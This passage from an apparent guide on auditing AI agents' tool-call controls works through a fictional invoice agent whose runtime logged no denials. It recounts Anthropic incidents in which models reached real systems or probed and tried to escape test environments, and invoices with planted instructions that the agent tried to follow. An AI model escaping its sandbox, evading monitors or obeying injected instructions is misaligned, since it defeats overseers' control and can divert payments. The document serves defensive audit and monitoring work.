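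Having several controls gives no added protection if they all fail together. Suppose the runtime and the gateway each let through 13.9% of forbidden calls, the 95% upper bound from a test of 20. If they failed independently, about 1.9% of forbidden calls would get through both (0.139 × 0.139). If both read the same policy file and the errors came from a mistake in that file, 13.9% would get through. The same reasoning applies to a control and its log if one fault can stop both.

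The number of lost records can also be a poor measure of how serious the loss is. The payment system lost two of its 20 records and the runtime lost 20, but the payment system's two are the most important to keep. The runtime or the gateway should normally stop a forbidden call, so a refusal at the payment system suggests that the call got past them or went around them.

### What can compensate for missing records

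A compensating control reduces the risk left by another control that falls short, so the company has to know which risk it wants to reduce. The runtime does not record the calls it blocks, which leaves at least two risks. The company may miss attempted fraud, and it has less evidence that forbidden calls were blocked.

| Possible compensating control | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
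| The gateway applies the same rules as the runtime | Stops and records calls that get past the runtime | Attempts the runtime blocks still leave no record |
| Staff phone suppliers each month to confirm account numbers | Finds a changed number before many payments go astray | Gives no warning of blocked attempts |
| A manager approves each payment | Can catch an odd amount or payee | The manager may not notice that the account number is new |
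| A separate program records every tool call the model produces | Preserves the attempt and its arguments | Doesn't show which rule stopped the call |

The separate program is the best of these at compensating for the missing records. The phone calls are useful against theft, but they don't compensate for the lack of a log, even if a company offers them as a substitute.

Under the PCAOB standard, a compensating control must also be precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material. Suppose the invoice agent handles $36 million of payments a year, and the auditor considers an error of $2 million material. If staff check every payment against supplier statements that cover $35 million of the total, at most $1 million goes unchecked, so a material error should not get through. If the statements cover only $20 million, up to $16 million goes unchecked, and the control is not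 precise enough.

The compensating control also needs its own evidence. In one example from PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which is no longer in force, repeated errors in the accounts between companies in a group amounted to a material weakness, partly because the compensating controls were not effective.

PCI DSS sets stricter conditions for compensating controls, which have their own appendix in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). According to the Council's *The New Approach to Reporting*, these controls are for organisations that can't meet a requirement as written because of documented technical or business constraints. An organisation might have such a constraint if its runtime vendor offers no way to log denials, but not if it could turn on the logging with a setting.

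WithPCI's *Appendix C Compensating Controls Worksheet*, an unofficial copy of the form, has the organisation write down the constraint and define the substitute control. The assessor then evaluates it every year.

According to WithPCI, a compensating control can't address a requirement that the organisation missed earlier, such as a task it should have done two quarters ago. If the company installed the recording program on 17 November, the program could help from that day on, but it couldn't supply records for the previous 45 weeks.

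The PCI Security Standards Council briefly offered a result called "in place with remediation" but removed it in December 2022, according to the revision notes in its *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D Merchant*, a self-assessment form. The remaining results seem to include no separate way to mark a requirement that a company met only after a repair.

### A model finding

Audit findings commonly include the condition (what the auditors found), the criterion (what should have been true), the cause and the effect. Findings under NIST's 2014 guide should include much of the same, such as which parts of a control fell short, how they differ from the expected state and what harm could follow.

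The invoice company uses its own three levels of severity. A gap is low if the missing records make little practical difference. It is medium if the company can't learn about blocked attempts, and high if a forbidden call could run without leaving a record. The finding for the runtime could read as follows:

| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Condition | On 16 November 2026, the runtime blocked 20 of 20 forbidden tool calls and recorded none of them. It has not recorded denials since the agent started work on 5 January. |
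| Criterion | The company's logging standard requires each enforcement point to record every tool call it denies. |
| Cause | The runtime writes a record only after a tool has run. The release checklist includes a test of blocking but no test of recording. |
| Effect | The company can't tell whether the runtime blocked any attempts to change suppliers' bank details in those 45 weeks, or which invoices caused them. It may have missed warnings of fraud. No forbidden call ran in the test. |
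| Rating | Blocking: satisfied for the tested calls, and since 5 January on the evidence of the settings history and a repeat test of the earlier settings. Recording: other than satisfied, medium severity. |

The last sentence under "effect" is needed because a reader might otherwise assume that money had moved. The cause includes the checklist as well as the code because a developer could fix this runtime and still release another next year with the same fault.

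The payment system needs a separate finding because its records disappear for a different reason. It lost fewer records, but medium severity seems right there too, given what a refusal at that point may mean.

Some changes to the facts would alter the runtime's rating:

| Change | New rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A separate program had kept every tool call since January | Recording: low | The company could match calls with results and recover the attempts |
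| The agent could only book meeting rooms | Recording: low | A missed attempt would matter little |
| One test call had changed the fictitious supplier's account number | Recording: high, with a separate finding on blocking | A forbidden call ran, and the runtime kept no record of its decision |
| Turning off the runtime's log also turned off its rules | Recording: high, or medium if the gateway would still stop and record the calls | One fault could let a call through and hide it |
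| Developers could edit the live settings without a trace | Recording: medium; blocking before the test: other than satisfied | Nothing shows that the rules were on |
| The logging standard covered only the gateway | No finding against that standard | The runtime would not have broken a requirement |

In the last case, the company could avoid the finding by writing a narrower standard, but the runtime would fail to record the same attempts, so the tester should still report the gap as a risk and recommend that the standard cover all three enforcement points.

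## Repairing the log and closing the finding

The invoice company has two medium-severity findings to close. Its runtime records no denials, and its payment system can lose refusals when the program that forwards them restarts. A developer could probably repair the runtime in a few days, but the company still wouldn't know what the runtime blocked in the previous 45 weeks. It would also need to test the new log to know whether it works.

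### The order of the work

1. Limit the grants that could do the most harm.
2. Establish when the gap began and which paths and agents it affects.
3. Stop the deletion of any records that might help.
4. Conduct a lookback, which means searching the surviving records for what the log missed.
5. Repair the logging at each enforcement point.
6. Retest every path.
7. Observe the repaired log during a period of normal operation.
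8. Rate the controls again.

Some of these steps overlap. Suspending deletion takes minutes and should happen on the first day, even if nobody yet knows which records matter. If the company keeps the full arguments of gateway calls for 90 days, those from before 18 August will already have been deleted by the test on 16 November, and each day of delay loses another day of records. Someone should also copy the old runtime and its settings before a developer changes them, because they may have to be run again for the lookback.

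The runtime blocked every forbidden call in the test, so the company doesn't have to switch the agent off. On 17 November, the company lowers the limit on drafts from $50,000 to $10,000 and stops the nightly run, which has no user whose permissions could restrict it. It also installs a small program between the runtime and the model that saves every tool call the model produces, so the company can at least see what the agent attempts from then on. Clerks have to draft the larger payments themselves, which is inconvenient but gives them a reason to ask when the repair will be finished.

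### Finding the edges of the gap

The runtime never recorded denials, so its gap began on 5 January, when the agent started work. The payment system's gap consists of many short intervals, one before each restart of the forwarding program. If the program restarts once a week and holds refusals for up to five seconds, the intervals since January total less than four minutes.

The company should then look for other agents on the same runtime, such as one that processes staff expenses. Those agents have the same gap, so the lookback and the repair have to cover them too.

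The scope of a lookback is easy to get wrong, as Anthropic (2026) found after its models reached real systems during hacking tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but the AI-driven search behind that scan missed a set in which Claude also had access. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

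An independent source might have exposed the omission sooner. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic about network logs from the test environments and whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July. A network log can show a connection from an environment that everyone believed was offline. Similarly, the invoice company can check its list of affected agents against the payment system's list of accounts.

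### Searching what survives

The runtime's denials left no records, but some of the events around them did:

| Missing denial | What may survive | What the company could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A change of bank details | The invoice with the planted instruction | The agent may have tried to follow it |
| A draft above the limit | Two smaller drafts for the same invoice | The agent may have split the payment after a denial |
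| A legitimate draft, blocked by mistake | An invoice that somebody paid late or by hand | A rule may be too strict |
| Reading invoices outside the agent's grants | Probably nothing | Nothing |

The company still has the roughly 22,500 invoices that the agent processed between January and November. It uses software to find any that mention new bank details, and staff read the 310 matches. They phone the suppliers and find that nine of the invoices are fraudulent. One is the invoice that led to the gateway's denial on 14 October. The other eight go back to 3 June, and the gateway recorded no denial for any of them.

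The team then replays those eight invoices in a copy of the system, with the model version, prompt and settings from the time and no connection to real accounts. It runs each invoice ten times. With six of them, the agent tries to change the bank details every time. With the other two, it tries in only some of the runs. (If the provider had retired the old model, the team would have to use a newer one, and the replay would be much weaker evidence.)

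The company can now say that someone had been sending it fraudulent invoices since at least June, and that the agent probably tried to follow at least six of them. Before the lookback, the earliest attempt the company knew about was in October.

The search may have missed others. To estimate how many, the team can write 50 fraudulent invoices of its own, mix them with the real ones and count how many of the 50 the software finds. If it finds 46, it probably misses about 8% of invoices like those. Filtering the matches to save reading time can remove more fraudulent invoices. According to thezvi, a second filter in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true ones.

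### Marking what someone reconstructed

The company should keep these results, but not as ordinary decision records. An entry for the invoice of 3 June could contain:

| Field | Reconstructed entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Reconstructed; no enforcement point wrote this |
| Written | 25 November 2026, by the lookback team |
| Time of the event | During the nightly run of 3 June; exact time unknown |
| Tool and arguments | Change bank details, supplier 1180, account number as on the invoice |
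| Decision | Probably denied by the runtime |
| Evidence | The invoice; ten out of ten replays; no record at the gateway; account unchanged |

Unlike a decision record, which is evidence of what the runtime did, this entry is evidence of what a team concluded almost six months later. If the team added eight ordinary-looking denials to the log, dated from June onward, an auditor who sampled them would count them as eight times the runtime's control worked. But the team only inferred that the runtime blocked those calls, partly from its belief that the control worked, so the auditor would be relying on the same assumption the audit was meant to test.

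The reconstructed entries belong in a separate file, in the order the team wrote them. Inserting them into an old log would break its hash chain, and recalculating the chain would hide the change the same way an intruder would hide tampering.

Some gaps in the log can't be filled. If the agent tried to read another office's invoices in March and the runtime stopped it, nothing in the payment system changed, and there may be no document that prompted the attempt. A replay doesn't help much, because the model might act differently each time and nobody knows which run to repeat. The company should record the number of these attempts as "unknown", because readers would take a zero to mean that there were none.

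### Eleven months of unfiltered traffic at Anthropic

Anthropic conducted a much larger lookback after one of its safeguards and that safeguard's log failed together. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the case, which Anthropic disclosed in its 14 August Risk Report.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block those that seek help with biological weapons. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms through which outside contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

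The cause was a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received nothing to review.

This failure involved classifiers that screen what people and models write, rather than a system that controls tool permissions. It was also worse than the invoice agent's failure because the blocking stopped along with the log. Anthropic therefore had to find out whether any misuse had succeeded, whereas the invoice company has to find out who tried to misuse its agent.

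It could investigate because it still had transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 went through every message that people had sent during those months, with instructions to flag harmful biological content:

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
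| All others | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Red-teaming here means trying to get harmful answers from a model to find its weaknesses. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts, but a handful of conversations had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog post on the disclosure, explains the company's reasoning that meaningful help with such a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks.

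*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the lookback as a review of retained transcripts, so it couldn't cover any that Anthropic no longer had. It also relied on Sonnet 5 to recognise harmful requests. Reading a random sample of the unflagged exchanges could still leave many harmful ones undetected. If staff read 3,000 and found nothing, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful ones would be 0.1%, or 133,000 of 133 million exchanges. Anthropic would learn more by hiding known harmful conversations among the real ones and counting how many Sonnet 5 caught.

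The red-teaming transcripts are a greater concern. If none of the 30 was harmful, up to 34 of the 378 could still have been, at the same level of confidence. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admits in a footnote to its report that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role could have hidden real attempts among the assigned ones. With only 378 transcripts, Anthropic could have read them all.

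Anthropic also raised its earlier estimate of the risk from its models helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, it rated this risk very low in a report that didn't consider the feedback platforms. It now says the risk in February was low. Separately, it raised its current risk rating for misaligned models from very low to low, mainly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

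A higher rating makes sense even though the lookback found no misuse, because the February estimate assumed a safeguard was running where it wasn't. Anthropic warns of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The invoice company should likewise correct any earlier report in which it treated an empty log as a sign of safety.

### The changes of 31 August

Two weeks after the Risk Report, Anthropic announced further changes to its monitoring in response to the incidents in which its models reached real systems during hacking tests. The announcement doesn't mention the contractors' traffic.

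Before those incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has now built a classifier to detect when a model aggressively tries to probe or escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much closer to an enforcement point for tool calls than the biological filter was. A similar classifier now covers higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it.

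Anthropic is extending its offline monitoring and building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls address the same kind of mistake as the misused flag, although Anthropic doesn't make the connection.

Anthropic resumed most training after a pause of several weeks, but kept some high-risk environments closed until someone could review them by hand, and others until an updated classifier was ready. The invoice company could also restore its agent's grants in stages, starting with the higher draft limit and ending with the unattended nightly run.

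### Owners, deadlines and the risk that remains

US federal agencies use a document called a plan of action and milestones to track repairs like these. NIST's catalogue of controls requires one for the weaknesses that an assessment finds, and the agency has to keep it up to date. The plan lists the tasks, the resources they need, the milestones and the date for each. The invoice company isn't a federal agency, but it can use the same format:

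| | Runtime | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of the team that maintains the runtime | Person responsible for the payment system |
| Repair | Record each decision when the runtime makes it | Save each refusal to disk until the central log confirms receipt |
| Interim measure | A separate program saves every tool call | No invoice runs while the forwarding program restarts |
| Resources | One developer for two weeks | One developer for one week |
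| Repair finished | 4 December | 27 November |
| Retest | 7 December | 7 December |
| Remaining risk | Unknown attempts between 5 January and 16 November | Refusals lost before earlier restarts |

The interim measures need an owner too, and someone has to check that they work. Otherwise the company could extend the deadline several times while relying on a program that stopped running in the first week.

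A deadline can also depend on an event instead of a date. According to thezvi, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development, and to use AI to search them for problems, by the time its models can speed up AI research by a set amount. This ties the protection to the risk, but it works only if the company recognises the event in time and doesn't redefine it. The invoice company's version is easier to check, because the nightly run stays off until the runtime passes its retest.

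Repairing the log won't recover the denials it failed to record, so someone with enough authority has to accept the risk from that gap or demand more work. In the federal system, a senior official explicitly accepts the remaining risk when authorising a system to operate. At the invoice company, this could be the finance director, who answers for any losses. The developer who missed the fault shouldn't make this decision.

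The acceptance should be specific and shouldn't cover future gaps. It could read, "The company can't identify every attempt that the runtime blocked between 5 January and 16 November 2026. Staff have confirmed all suppliers' account numbers and searched all invoices. I accept the remaining uncertainty for that period." If the finance director also allows the agent to keep working until the repair is finished, that permission needs an expiry date.

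The company should limit who can read the plan, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses is useful to an attacker. Anthropic withholds some weaknesses in its internal monitoring from the public version of its Risk Report for a similar reason. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also says that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking that monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them, and the rest are the kind of item that needs an owner and a date.

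### Repairing and retesting the invoice agent

The developer changes the runtime to write a full decision record before it allows or blocks a call. If the runtime can't save the record, it still blocks forbidden calls and holds any payment. The developer also adds a test of recording to the release checklist, because the lack of one helped cause the gap. In the payment system, the forwarding program now saves refusals to disk and deletes each one only after the central log confirms receipt.

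On 7 December the tester repeats the original 60 calls. Each of the three enforcement points blocks and records all 20 of its calls. This confirms that the known faults are gone. However, 60 calls with no missing records are only enough for the company to claim, with 95% confidence, that it records at least 95% of such denials.

The company wants to claim that it records at least 99% of denials. By the same formula as for blocked calls, it needs 299 test denials with none missing from the log. If the true recording rate were 99%, the probability of recording all 299 would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

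The company should decide the number of calls and the permitted losses before it starts:

| Missing records permitted | Test denials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

If a record goes missing from a test of 299 calls, the company can't just add calls until the result looks good enough, because some systems that don't meet the standard would eventually pass that way.

Because the test requires a perfect score out of 299, it can also fail a system that meets the 99% standard. A system that records 99.5% of denials has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that records 99.9% will fail about a quarter of the time. Each missing record still needs an explanation, even if the system meets the standard.

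The 299 calls must represent the denials that the claim covers. If the company divided them among the three enforcement points, each would get only about 100, and the claim would hold only for that mix. The tester therefore sends 299 calls to each point, or 897 in total. These calls cover every path on the list, every forbidden function, runs with and without a user, and quiet and busy times.

Even this could miss the original fault in the payment system. With one restart a week and a vulnerable interval of five seconds, 299 calls at random times would have only about a 0.25% chance of including one that the old program would have lost. The tester therefore also makes forbidden calls and immediately restarts the forwarding program, repeating this sequence 20 times.

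In the larger retest, all 897 calls are blocked, but the payment system's central log contains only 298 of its 299 refusals. The 20 extra refusals from the forced restarts all arrive, but after one restart the central log treats a refusal from the main test as a duplicate and discards it. The developer corrects the rule for duplicates. Because the software has changed since the earlier calls, the tester sends the payment system 299 new ones on 10 December. This time every record arrives, including those from another 20 restarts.

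### When to close the finding

The company could close both findings on 10 December, or wait until the repaired logs have worked for a while:

| | Close after the retest | Close after 30 more days |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The tested calls left complete records | Records also kept arriving through restarts, updates and the end of a month |
| What could still go wrong | A fault that appears only in daily use | A rarer fault, or a path nobody has listed |
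| Cost | The company may have to reopen the finding | The interim measures and extra checks last longer |
| Suitable for | A simple repair to a low-severity gap | A control that handles payments or depends on several programs |

An expired certificate, a full disk or a new software release can break a log that has passed its retest. But if every finding stays open for months, managers may stop distinguishing faults that still exist from repaired ones that are only waiting for their closing date. The company can avoid this by marking a finding "repaired, under observation" after the retest.

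The PCAOB standard supports waiting before closing a finding, at least for financial controls. If a company replaces a deficient control before the date of its yearly assessment, the new control must have been in effect long enough for the auditor to test how it operates. The standard doesn't set a number of days. The period should be long enough to include the events that caused the original fault, so 30 days would be too short for a task that runs only once a quarter.

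Anthropic used conditions of this kind in the spring of 2026. It froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and allowed them back into training runs only after their problems were fixed and they passed a new review. Teams that had moved to urgent security work also had to meet strict criteria before returning to their normal jobs, and most had met them by early summer.

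Ideally, someone who didn't make the repair decides whether it meets the criteria. Anthropic plans to have METR independently review the incidents in its hacking tests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but had not requested one for the August report, according to The Next Web. The invoice company could use its internal auditor or a tester from another team.

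The company writes down its criteria before the observation period starts on 11 December:

- Hourly test denials on every path leave complete records within five minutes.
- Every tool call saved by the separate program has a matching decision in the runtime's log.
- The forwarding program restarts at least four times without losing a refusal.
- The lookback is finished, and the finance director has signed the acceptance for the earlier period.
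- If a record goes missing, the team finds the cause, repairs it and starts the 30 days again.

Over 30 days, the schedule produces 720 test denials on each path. The second criterion also covers real calls, which may include some that nobody thought to test.

The 30 days end on 9 January without a missing record, and the tester rates the controls again on 11 January. Blocking is still satisfied. Recording is satisfied from 7 December at the runtime and from 10 December at the payment system. It stays "other than satisfied" for the earlier part of 2026, because the repair can't change what the company failed to record. The auditor's opinion on the year has to take both periods into account.
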